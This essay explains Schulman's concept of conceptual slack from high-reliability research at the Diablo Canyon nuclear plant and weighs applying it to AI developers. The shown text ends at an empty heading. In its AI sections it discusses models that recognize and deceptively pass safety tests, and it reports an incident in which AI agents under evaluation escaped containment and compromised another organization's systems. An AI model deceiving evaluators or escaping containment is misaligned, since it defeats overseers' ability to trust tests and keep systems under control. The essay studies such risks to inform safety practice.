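# Conceptual slack: Paul Schulman's case for internal disagreement, and its use at AI developers

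## The Diablo Canyon study and research on reliable organizations

In organization theory, conceptual slack means differences among an organization's members in the theories, models or causal assumptions they apply to its technology and work. The political scientist Paul Schulman introduced the term in a 1993 article, *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability*, after fieldwork at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant on the Californian coast. Schulman held that these differences make a hazardous organization more reliable. His claim is part of the wider research on high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run a hazardous technology at high capacity with very few serious failures. Naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples, and hospitals have since tried to learn from them. Companies that build advanced AI are a more recent candidate for applying this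 research. How much they can learn from Schulman depends first on what the researchers saw at Diablo Canyon, and on how far one well-run plant can support a general claim.

### The Berkeley project and normal accident theory

The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marines; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, who taught organizational behavior at the business school. Schulman, a professor at Mills College in nearby Oakland, worked with them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group had become interested in a series of catastrophes that appeared to have organizational causes, including the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. They decided to start by studying organizations that could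 easily have failed but had not.

They had to reckon with the view of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Perrow and La Porte had both served on a commission that studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant at President Jimmy Carter's request. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the argument that became normal accident theory. It is based on two properties of a technical system. Interactive complexity means that components can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. In a system with both properties, a small fault can spread faster than operators can work out what is happening.

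Perrow thought that such systems will sometimes fail catastrophically however well an organization runs them, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an added safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if their accidents would have extremely serious consequences.

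The Berkeley group had read the same literature and expected much the same thing. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes their surprise at finding that some hazardous organizations did far better than the literature predicted. Such organizations also could not safely learn by trial and error, as most organizations do, because they might not survive their first serious error. La Porte regarded the project as a continuation of Perrow's work, but Scott Sagan, in a 1993 book on the safety of nuclear weapons, cast the two as rivals, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. Much of the later discussion has followed Sagan.

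*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) lists the three operations that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts had begun to study: air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy carriers, and the management of the electricity grid at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that serves much of northern and central California. According to Bourrier, Diablo Canyon, which PG&E also ran, was added later.

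### Six months at the plant

In early fall 1989 managers at Diablo Canyon gave the team nearly complete access to their operations. La Porte and Thomas (1993) report in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* that the researchers spent more than 100 person-days there over the next six months, at all hours. They interviewed over 100 people, including control operators, maintenance staff, engineers and senior managers. The senior researchers took the training and tests for unescorted entry to the plant's secure areas. The team visited in twos and threes for a few days at a time, sat in on shift changes and the plant manager's Friday staff meeting, and surveyed about half of the 1,100 employees.

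They also divided the work. Roberts ran the surveys of organizational culture, Rochlin followed the reactor operators, and La Porte looked at how the plant dealt with its regulators. Schulman took maintenance and the outages, the scheduled shutdowns in which the plant refuels a reactor and carries out repairs. An outage brought in more than 400 contract workers, raised the chance of radiation exposure, and stopped a reactor that earned $2.4 million a day at full power. During the fieldwork the plant cut one outage from the usual 90 days or so to about 70, and it finished the next in 58. By then it had been running for five years, after a decade of controversy, and had a reputation as one of the best-run nuclear plants in the country.

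In the radiation protection unit, the researchers asked a senior manager what it was like to work under constant inspection, and his answer surprised them. He said that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, arrived expecting a cover-up. So he would write a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems, hand it to them, and invite them to check whether he was right and to tell him if his solutions were not working.

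Little in the research on regulation had prepared the team for this. Most researchers assumed that a firm will resist a regulator, try to win it over, or do the minimum that the rules demand. At Diablo Canyon, La Porte and Thomas counted about 125 on-site positions for inspecting, auditing or reviewing safety and quality, more than a tenth of the workforce. Some of the groups doing this work answered to the plant's own managers and others to executives 200 miles away in San Francisco, which made it harder for any one manager to withhold bad news. Some groups competed to be first to find a significant error. Each year the plant convened about 130 review groups to trace the causes of problems.

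The plant's staff also had a practical reason to be candid. The NRC kept two resident inspectors at the plant but relied on staff to report problems themselves, and it was harshest about errors that its own people found first. When a small mistake was found in an appendix to an engineering drawing, seven years after engineers had filed it, the NRC imposed a substantial fine and required a review of all the drawings. A resident inspector could delay a restart for days. La Porte and Thomas concede that the NRC's power might explain much of the plant's behavior, though they thought the staff's professionalism went well beyond fear of the regulator. Engineers could also usually get money for an improvement if they could make a technical case for it. An organization with a weaker regulator and a tighter budget might behave quite differently.

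Diablo Canyon had over 4,500 written procedures, and the number was growing by about ten percent a year. One senior engineer reckoned that they were 80 percent of the way to "totally proceduralizing" the system. But the analysts who worked on the procedures assumed that every one had a potential flaw. "If it seems right, we get nervous," they said. Schulman centered his argument on this distrust. Managers with narrow margins, he wrote, feel tempted to lock in performance through elaborate rules, formal authority and sharply separated jobs. He used Diablo Canyon to argue that organizations do better to manage fluctuations in their working relationships and practices than to try to eliminate them.

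### The five principles

Karl Weick, an organization theorist who had joined the Berkeley group early on, later drew the findings together in a 1999 paper with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) presents the result as five principles. People in HROs treat any lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system (preoccupation with failure). They resist a single easy interpretation of events (reluctance to simplify). They watch front-line work closely (sensitivity to operations), build the capacity to recover from surprises (commitment to resilience), and let decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank (deference to expertise). The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, places conceptual slack under reluctance to simplify, so someone who learns only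 the five headings will not meet Schulman's term.

### Objections to the evidence

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations they already believed to be reliable. Roberts concedes that most HRO research still selects on the dependent variable, meaning that researchers pick their cases by the outcome they want to explain. Studying only successes can't show whether their habits distinguish them from failures, because a badly run plant might have held just as many reviews.

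Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, used fieldwork from 1992 and 1993 to supply part of the missing comparison. Both plants seemed to her to be HROs, and they had similar technology and regulation, but they organized maintenance very differently. At one plant, managers spent eighteen months preparing for each outage, froze the plan four months ahead and discouraged late changes, even good ones. A worker who found a fault in a procedure had to go through a foreman to reach an engineer. The other plant had no detailed long-term plan, and foremen and their crews rewrote procedures themselves, subject to review by a committee of managers. Bourrier's result counts against treating any one practice at Diablo Canyon as necessary for reliability. It cannot show which practices help, since neither plant performed poorly.

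La Porte and Thomas say that their case is not representative. PG&E was one of about 70 utilities that ran nuclear reactors in the United States, and it was the only one they had studied. They argue that a researcher should generalize from a case to a theory, not to other cases. This seems right for their question. If the literature leads one to expect that regulated firms will never do more than the rules require, a single firm that routinely does more is enough to put that expectation in doubt.

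The defense is less useful against Perrow, who predicted that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems will happen eventually. Five good years at a plant are consistent with that. The defense also does not establish Schulman's causal claim. Better support for that claim would be evidence that reliability fell in places where disagreement had disappeared. Perrow also complained that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Bourrier defends the value of long fieldwork but notes that the group published little about its methods, so outsiders have few ways to check its work.

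Roberts acknowledges that the team studied subunits of much larger organizations and may have solved the wrong problem by doing so. Among later failures of reliability, Roberts lists the explosion of a PG&E pipeline in San Bruno, California. A pipeline is a different operation from a nuclear plant, so the explosion is not evidence against what the team saw at PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant. But it does suggest that good habits in one part of a company don't necessarily spread to the rest, and that nobody could have vouched for PG&E as a whole by looking only at its best plant.

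Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues, including Dulac, doubt that the HRO category has a definite meaning. Roberts proposed in 1990 that an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Leveson and her colleagues object that almost any organization still in business would pass this test, because one can imagine a failure at every second of a hazardous operation. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and by that measure landings on aircraft carriers do rather badly.

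Roberts grants that researchers still disagree about the definition, and points to criteria that Rochlin published in 1993. These mostly describe the demands on an organization. For example, it must stay reliable to keep operating, and it cannot easily trade safety for output. An organization could meet most of the criteria and still have a serious accident, which makes the label easier to defend but also means that it does not show an organization is safe.

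Dulac and colleagues also deny that the Berkeley cases contradict Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. But their list of the Berkeley cases omits Diablo Canyon, and La Porte and Thomas note that Perrow had classed its technology as complex and tightly coupled. On this point, the nuclear plant is a harder case for the critics than the carriers are. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), would still want to examine the plant's design, because they think both Perrow and the HRO researchers used loose definitions of complexity and coupling.

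Dulac and colleagues also respond to La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 claim that people in HROs know almost everything technical about what they are doing. They argue that where knowledge is so complete, standard safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily. The hard cases are systems like the Space Shuttle, which flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. This objection bears directly on Schulman's case, because people at Diablo Canyon would have had little to disagree about if they had known exactly how the plant could fail. But according to Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's principles, the staff reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor deduced all the ways it could fail.

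## What conceptual slack is and how it could prevent errors

If nobody at a plant knows every way it can fail, any single account of how it works probably contains mistakes. Schulman's 1993 article is about why organizations tend to settle on one account anyway, and what they lose by doing so.

### The argument of the 1993 article

Schulman thought stricter rules were likely to backfire, even though they are an understandable response when an organization has little spare money or time and little room for mistakes. In his view, they remove slack, the looseness that lets people adjust when conditions differ from what the rule-writers expected. For example, a procedure for restarting a pump rests on a theory of why pumps stop. Someone who must follow it to the letter has no opportunity to apply another theory, even if this pump stopped for a reason the rule-writers never considered.

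Schulman's alternative was for people to keep adjusting their arrangements with one another. The article's title borrows a term for this, "negotiated order", from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who studied psychiatric hospitals in the early 1960s. Strauss and his colleagues used it for the everyday bargaining staff do to keep an institution running when its formal rules don't settle what to do.

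Research at other plants supports the claim about how managers respond. Drawing on a decade of work in the nuclear and chemical industries, Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka (2002) found in *Learning From Organizational Experience* that investigators typically traced a problem to someone's failure to follow the rules, and that managers then wanted more training, more supervision or more detailed procedures. At one nuclear plant, one of three men changing light bulbs in a machine shop climbed onto the roof of a shed inside the building. A panel gave way and he fell ten feet, breaking his shoulder blade and a rib. The investigators suspected a local culture of risk-taking, but most of their recommendations were meant to improve compliance, including a full-time safety officer and more detailed guidelines for working at height.

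In that case the existing rules were probably right, since a harness would have stopped the fall. Rules work well against a familiar hazard with a known remedy, and Schulman's argument is stronger when the hazard is poorly understood.

His claim that rules remove slack also needs qualifying, because Diablo Canyon had thousands of written procedures and its staff still held rival explanations. This seems to be because they distrusted the procedures and kept revising them, and each revision gave people a chance to disagree about how the equipment worked. In Bourrier's comparison, the plant that discouraged late changes to its plans also seemed reliable, which further complicates Schulman's argument.

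### Resource, control and conceptual slack

Management research usually treats slack as spare resources. *Cut them some slack*, a study of the hospital workforce, describes it as time, budget or capacity beyond the minimum a task requires. Schulman distinguished this resource slack from two other kinds. Control slack is individuals' freedom to act without direction from the formal chain of command. Conceptual slack exists when people hold different theories of how the technology works. A maintenance crew with two days to spare has resource slack, and a foreman who may reorder the crew's jobs without asking has control slack. If the foreman and an engineer disagree about why a valve keeps sticking, the plant has conceptual slack.

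An organization can have plenty of one kind of slack and little of another. *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organizations, explains that spare resources reduce conflict because projects with different goals no longer have to compete for money. Conceptual slack consists of disagreement, so a rich organization may have none. Money could even weaken the effect of conceptual slack if each camp can fund its own project and never has to answer the other. Still, testing a second explanation takes time and staff, so an organization without spare resources may be unable to do it.

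The same review notes that spare resources usually follow from good performance. Diablo Canyon may therefore have had the resources for its many reviews only because it was already running well, which complicates Schulman's causal claim.

Some later writers have loosened the definition. Queensland University of Technology's *Module 5*, a textbook chapter for managers, quotes Schulman as calling diverse theories "a hedge against surprise and analytical error", but then treats them as a "head-full" of ideas that gives one manager more options. *Making Room for Slack* (Rayo and Saurin, 2019), which is about designing healthcare systems, explains the term as "multiple available perspectives". Neither version requires people to disagree. Someone who can think of three explanations still has to pick one to act on, and there may be no colleague who is committed to either of the others.

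Conceptual slack can coexist with agreement about which failures are unacceptable. Engineers can argue over why a coolant pump vibrates while agreeing that the reactor core must never melt. In later work with Emery Roe, Schulman called such an outcome a precluded event, a failure that an organization agrees must never happen and manages to prevent outright. The agreement gives people with rival theories a common purpose, so evidence about the plant can help settle their dispute. If some of them would accept a release of radiation in exchange for more output, evidence about pumps couldn't resolve that disagreement.

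An organization can preclude an event without eliminating the errors that could lead to it. Schulman (2021) describes error as a possibility, "if not an ongoing fact of life", in organizations that operate hazardous systems. Conceptual slack is meant to help people catch these errors before they cause the event.

### How a disagreement could catch an error

According to the Field Guide, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld place conceptual slack under reluctance to simplify, alongside a skepticism that leads people to double-check a colleague's judgment instead of deferring to it. Traficom's summary of the later book helps explain this placement by noting that every organization has to ignore most of what its people see to get any work done. If everyone accepts the same simple interpretation, everyone will ignore the same things.

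Suppose, for example, that a cooling pump has shut itself down twice in a month. A technician thinks a faulty sensor is raising false alarms, while an engineer thinks debris is restricting water flow into the pump. So the technician checks the sensor's calibration records, and the engineer checks the inlet pressure, which someone convinced of a sensor fault would have no reason to look at. The engineer then has to object before the crew replaces the sensor and restarts the pump, because a later objection could help only with the next incident.

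The two of them negotiate and agree that the crew will replace the sensor, but the operators will watch the inlet pressure for a week and stop the pump if it falls below a set level. At the end of the week the pressure is normal, and the managers decide that the technician was right. The engineer's explanation stays in the file, along with the readings that would support it. If the pump stops again, the staff already have a second explanation to test.

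The process can break down at any of these points. Petitta and Martínez-Córcoles (2022), in *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management*, divide reluctance to simplify into two activities, seeking out divergent views and then renegotiating and integrating them. They add, following earlier work by Sutcliffe, that integration is easier where people trust and respect each other. Without integration, the plant in the example would have two theories and no agreed plan for the pump. But if integration succeeds completely, everyone ends up with the same model and the conceptual slack is gone, so it matters that the losing explanation remains available.

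Explanations can also get lost when a team hands a question up the hierarchy. Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph, in *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, studied 27 teams at three nuclear power plants whose task was to report the causes of problems to managers and recommend corrective actions. If such a team argues over two causes but reports only one, the managers won't learn that the team disagreed.

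### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

The number of flaws that get past reviewers can depend heavily on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. In an example that is not Schulman's, three reviewers check each piece of work, and each misses 20 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, 0.8 percent of flaws get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 percent if they all miss the same flaws.

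Now suppose that the three share a wrong model that hides 10 percent of flaws from all of them. Each still misses 20 percent overall, so each misses one in nine of the remaining flaws. The proportion of flaws that all three miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent. That is more than twelve times as many as before, but a manager who tested the reviewers one at a time would see no difference between the two groups. AI systems that check each other's work could have the same problem if they share blind spots.

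Disagreement can also stop sound work. Suppose that any one of three reviewers can halt a job, and that each raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound jobs, independently of the others. Together they would stop 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, of sound jobs. If one job in a hundred is flawed, then out of 1,000 jobs the three reviewers would wrongly stop about 141 and catch almost all of the ten flawed ones. A single reviewer would wrongly stop about 50 and catch eight. Whether catching two more flaws justifies some 90 more stoppages depends on how much harm a flaw can do and how much a stoppage costs, which at Diablo Canyon could be millions of dollars a day.

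The managers could require two reviewers to object before work stops. False stoppages would then fall to 0.7 percent, but 10.4 percent of flaws would get through even if the reviewers' misses were fully independent, slightly worse than the result with the shared wrong model. A majority vote can therefore lose most of the benefit of having reviewers who think differently. It may be better to let a single objection trigger a quick check, and to stop work only if the check supports the objection.

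The illustration assumes that reviewers with different theories miss different flaws, but they may miss the same ones. For example, two engineers who disagree about a pump can still rely on the same faulty gauge.

### Redundancy, requisite variety and psychological safety

Conceptual slack differs from redundancy, the use of backups in case one component or person fails. In the same example, adding a fourth reviewer would cut the missed flaws from 0.8 to 0.16 percent if the misses were independent, but only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent with the shared wrong model. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues more broadly that simple redundancy is an inefficient way to gain resilience and can even hamper reliability. Conceptual slack addresses a narrower problem, that identical backups can all fail for the same reason.

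W. Ross Ashby formulated the principle of requisite variety in the 1950s as part of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Queensland University of Technology explains that coping with a wide variety of inputs takes a wide variety of responses. Rival theories are one source of varied responses, but a crew that agreed entirely about its equipment could still have many responses ready, and two engineers who disagreed about the cause of every fault might both recommend a shutdown each time.

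Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson, who developed the concept for work teams, found in a 1996 study that better-led nursing units reported more errors, apparently because their staff were more open about them. People are unlikely to voice a rival theory unless they feel safe doing so, but psychological safety doesn't ensure that anyone has a rival theory.

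Carroll and colleagues treat the two as separate stages in how an organization learns. At the open stage, people respect one another and feel safe to admit doubt. At the deep learning stage, they can also identify and challenge the assumptions behind their practices. By 2002 a typical nuclear plant might identify over 2,000 problems a year, 90 percent of which it would once have ignored. Yet even the best plants had trouble looking for causes deeper than equipment faults, human error and inadequate procedures. Staff had become much more willing to report problems but not much better at questioning their shared explanations.

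### Devil's advocates and authentic dissent

Managers who worry about too much agreement sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of his or her own view. If this worked as well as real disagreement, an organization could produce conceptual slack on demand. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it does in experiments published in 2001.

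In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared small groups containing someone who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, differing in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any version of devil's advocacy. A companion paper, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, reported that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. One plausible explanation is that people feel little pressure to reconsider when the person arguing may not believe the argument.

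Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers from various organizations. Groups of three had to make a decision and could ask for more information first. Groups tend to ask for material that supports what they already favor, and real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The result is particularly relevant to Schulman's argument because it concerns which evidence people look for.

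A later experiment tested whether dissent helps when the dissenter is also wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when no member initially favored the best candidate. This is the best experimental support for the idea that an organization can benefit from several mistaken models if they are mistaken in different ways.

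These experiments lasted hours at most, and the participants had no careers at stake. At a plant, a dissenter has to work with the same colleagues for years and may object to many decisions that turn out well. The results make Schulman's mechanism more plausible, but a manager can't use them to judge how much disagreement a hazardous organization can sustain, or for how long.

### Michael Peck and the earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon

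An organization can hear a dissenter and still reject the view, as the NRC did in a dispute about Diablo Canyon itself two decades after Schulman's article. Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant for about five years. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion under the agency's formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its technical or regulatory positions.

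Peck was concerned about new findings on nearby faults, including the Shoreline fault, which geologists had identified just off the coast in 2008. The plant's license required it to be able to shut down safely in an earthquake of a given strength, and PG&E's own analysis suggested that these faults could shake the ground harder than that. Peck argued that the reactors should not run until PG&E had shown, by the methods in its license, that the plant's equipment would survive. The NRC held that an earlier analysis of the larger Hosgri fault already covered the danger, because it assumed stronger shaking than the newly studied faults would produce.

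An NRC panel reviewed the opinion, and the head of the office responsible for reactors rejected it in May 2014. Peck appealed. The Associated Press reported the dispute in August. In September, the agency's executive director for operations turned down the appeal, and the NRC published the documents.

The disagreement was partly legal, since it concerned which earthquake analysis the license made binding. But it was also about which model of the ground and the equipment is good enough to show that a reactor is safe, and that part fits Schulman's definition. Because it took place inside the regulator, it offers little evidence about whether the plant's own engineers still disagreed with one another.

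The people who heard Peck's case had to answer his technical argument in writing, and anyone can now read the record. Dissenters can be wrong, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the procedure failed. If the NRC shut a reactor every time an inspector objected, every inspector would have a veto, like the three reviewers who can each halt the work. No earthquake has damaged the plant since, but large earthquakes are so rare that this doesn't show whether Peck was right.

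Whether the NRC kept its conceptual slack depends on what its staff did afterwards. Schulman defines conceptual slack in terms of the models people apply to their work, so an archived opinion counts only if someone still uses it to decide what to examine. By 2014 Peck was teaching at the NRC's training center in Tennessee, away from the plant's day-to-day inspection. However, before Peck filed his dissent, the NRC had responded to the 2011 Fukushima disaster by ordering every US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard. PG&E was still working on its reassessment when Peck lost his appeal, and that work kept the question of ground motion open.

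## Whether the idea applies to AI developers

Researchers have recommended HRO practices for AI since at least 2018. They have mostly borrowed the general principles, so anyone arguing for conceptual slack at AI developers has to extend Schulman's argument to organizations he did not study.

### Proposals to apply HRO research to AI

Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that society should deploy AI in high-risk settings only where the surrounding organization can maintain high reliability. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alerts were wrong. A police force could cope with that if staff carefully checked every match, but an officer facing someone believed to be armed has no time to check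 a false alarm from a body camera.

Dietterich's account of reluctance to simplify comes close to conceptual slack. High-reliability organizations bring together people with varied expertise so that they will interpret the same event differently, and hire for interpersonal skill because those interpretations will conflict. But for AI, he advises building systems from several different models in case one contains a critical error. This makes the software diverse, whereas Schulman's definition concerns the people who run it.

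A more recent proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would have outside auditors judge an AI developer's safety culture on a scale from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame one another, to "generative" or high-reliability. Auditors would ask whether staff look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. A developer could do well on that scale even if all its staff had the same theory of where the weaknesses were.

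Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, turns HRO principles into rules for researchers. Reluctance to simplify becomes a duty to keep a structured record of what they do not know, and preoccupation with failure becomes adversarial review by default, with career credit for people who find flaws. Navaie also checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals and behavior compatible with human values. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, so it gives only a rough idea of the field, but it suggests that researchers admit uncertainty much more often than they report a check by someone who might disagree.

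In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) want developers to involve "curmudgeons", critics whose job is to question safety claims and trace plausible paths to failure. They cite Nemeth's experiments on devil's advocates and warn that appointing an official dissenter may achieve little. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions.

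*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan instead of HRO research. Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The paper recommends that developers document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release a product. Michael Peck had a similar right to a written answer at the NRC.

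Dietterich, Kroll and colleagues, and Barkett and colleagues do not use the term conceptual slack. *The AI Two-Step*, a short essay by Ansell, who directs the Berkeley research center to which Schulman belongs, does not use it either. The essay contrasts organizations that let employees inspect and repair their technology with those that let only specialists do so. This contrast is relevant to Schulman's idea because people who cannot see how a system works have little basis for forming their own theory of it.

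### Schulman's conditions for high reliability

Schulman has warned against applying HRO research too broadly. In the 2021 essay on error and uncertainty, Schulman wrote that HROs "are not experimental or R&D organizations developing new, untried technical systems". Their way of managing error depends on several conditions, and AI developers meet few of them.

HROs run mature technology that they understand from physical principles and long experience. They also have what Schulman calls control variables, features that operators can adjust with a predictable effect. For example, a grid dispatcher can raise generation or reroute power and know roughly what will happen. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict what a model will be able to do, so they train it and then test it to find out. As Barkett and colleagues point out, evaluators cannot verify that whatever made a model behave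 safely in a test will also make it behave safely in use.

A power plant also produces the same output for decades, so its staff gain a lot of experience with it. But AI developers keep replacing their models, and users use each one in new ways. Aviation regulators can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie argues that no such figure would make sense for alignment, which lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions.

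The engineers who keep an AI company's online services running may fit Schulman's description much better, because they can measure downtime and learn from every outage. Kroll and colleagues describe how site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google documented, gives such teams an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a service exceeds it, the company delays new features. But companies profit from keeping a service available, and anyone can tell when it is down, neither of which is reliably true of safety.

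In an HRO, staff can easily tell whether an action was an error. Some mistakes in AI are just as clear. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward, and the model learned overnight to write sexually explicit text. A model that passes a safety test is harder to judge, because it may be safe or may have recognized the test. Barkett and colleagues concede that the line between a worrying anomaly and normal behavior is often unclear.

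HROs tend to treat such doubt as a reason to stop. According to Schulman, someone at a nuclear plant who says "we're operating outside of analysis" can cause a shutdown. AI developers go beyond their earlier analysis whenever they train a more capable model, so they could not apply that rule without giving up much of their work.

HROs also agree on their precluded events, and everyone would know if one happened. Researchers who write about AI safety do not agree on which events to preclude. Navaie includes loss of human control over advanced AI among the outcomes that must never occur, whereas Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and want to focus on harms from systems already in use. A single company could still draw up its own list, and some entries should be uncontroversial, such as a repeat of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that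 OpenAI was still evaluating escaped their containment and compromised another organization's working systems.

That incident also complicates Schulman's distinction between HROs and research organizations. He argues that people forgive a research organization many failures if it succeeds in the end, while an HRO counts as successful only until its next failure. Here an experiment did damage outside the company while the agents were still being tested. AI developers may therefore need to be as reliable as HROs while they are still doing research, even though they lack the conditions that make that possible.

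Finally, many HROs can suspend service when conditions are unsafe, and regulators will support them. Public dread of an accident helps maintain that support and spending on safety. PG&E lost money whenever a reactor stopped, but as a utility it kept its customers. An AI developer that pauses may lose business and staff to a rival. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition has shifted the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, and that developers largely write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them. Managers at an AI developer can still decide to pause, but they have less outside backing than the head of a nuclear plant.

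### Why rival theories might matter more in AI

All these conditions concern how HROs manage error as a whole, and Schulman did not present them as requirements for conceptual slack. AI developers' failure to meet them can be an argument for conceptual slack, because a single account of a new kind of AI model probably contains more mistakes than a single account of a mature reactor.

The 2021 essay gives this reply some support. It describes HRO staff challenging the assumptions in their models and comparing alternatives because a model may be wrong. Schulman also argues that in major accidents, from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, somebody usually knew of the danger or could have worked it out, but the people in charge did not receive the information or disregarded it. He calls such dangers "unknown knowns". If AI accidents turn out to be similar, a developer would benefit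 from having people with different ideas of what could go wrong.

Suppose a model passes a test in which it had a chance to cheat. One researcher thinks training has made it honest, and another thinks it realized it was being tested. The first would probably run more tests of the same kind, while the second would look for signs that the model had recognized the test, and then disguise the next one as ordinary work. Without the second researcher, the company might collect a great deal of evidence without being able to tell which explanation is right.

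AI developers have an advantage over nuclear plants in resolving internal disagreements. They can test competing views by running copies of a model through thousands of trials, whereas plant operators can't deliberately melt a reactor core to see who is right.

### When the evidence cannot settle an argument

More trials help only if the two explanations predict different results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the explanations start out equally likely, and that an honest model would pass the test 95 percent of the time and a model that recognizes tests would pass 90 percent of the time. One pass raises the probability that the model is honest from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Ten independent passes raise it only to about 63 percent, and repeated runs of similar tests would not really be independent.

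In the cooling pump dispute, the staff would soon have a good idea who was right. If normal water pressure is 95 percent likely with a faulty sensor and 20 percent likely with debris in the pipe, one normal reading raises the probability of a sensor fault from 50 to 83 percent. The two researchers at the AI developer, by contrast, could disagree for years while managers acted on whichever theory supported the planned release date.

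The disguised test could change this. If a model that recognizes ordinary tests would pass the disguised one only 30 percent of the time, a single pass makes it about 76 percent likely that the model is honest. The dissenter's value therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can devise such a test. This may become harder as models improve, and Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be a sign of deception.

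The 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a correct dissenter can lose when feedback is weak. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the booster rockets, argued that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Shuttles had returned from earlier flights with eroded seals. Barkett and colleagues recount that NASA had come to read each safe return as support for flying again. But a safe return was weak evidence, because unreliable seals would still hold on most flights. The engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and their managers and NASA overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

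NASA and its contractor had conceptual slack that night, but it did not prevent the disaster. The shuttle may also be a better comparison for advanced AI than Diablo Canyon, because its engineers had relatively few flights to learn from. But Barkett and colleagues chose their cases from disasters, so their cases cannot show how often overruled objectors are wrong.

Acting on untested theories can also do harm. Schulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a problem that HRO methods can't address, because doctors had no systematic studies to guide treatment of a new virus. He cites one physician's judgment that frantic prescribing, especially of hydroxychloroquine, probably did more harm than good. An organization with many theories and no way to test them may make more kinds of mistakes.

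An AI developer could still benefit from an unresolved disagreement by deciding in advance how to act on one. High-reliability organizations deliberately accept some errors of excess caution to avoid errors of overconfidence. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which a developer releases a model in stages and needs positive evidence of safety before each new stage. The developer would only need to know that the evidence had not yet settled an objection, not which researcher was right. But this rule also delays safe models, perhaps for a long time if no decisive test exists. Kroll and colleagues add that the organization must agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, or people will reargue the matter each time.

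### What hospitals can show

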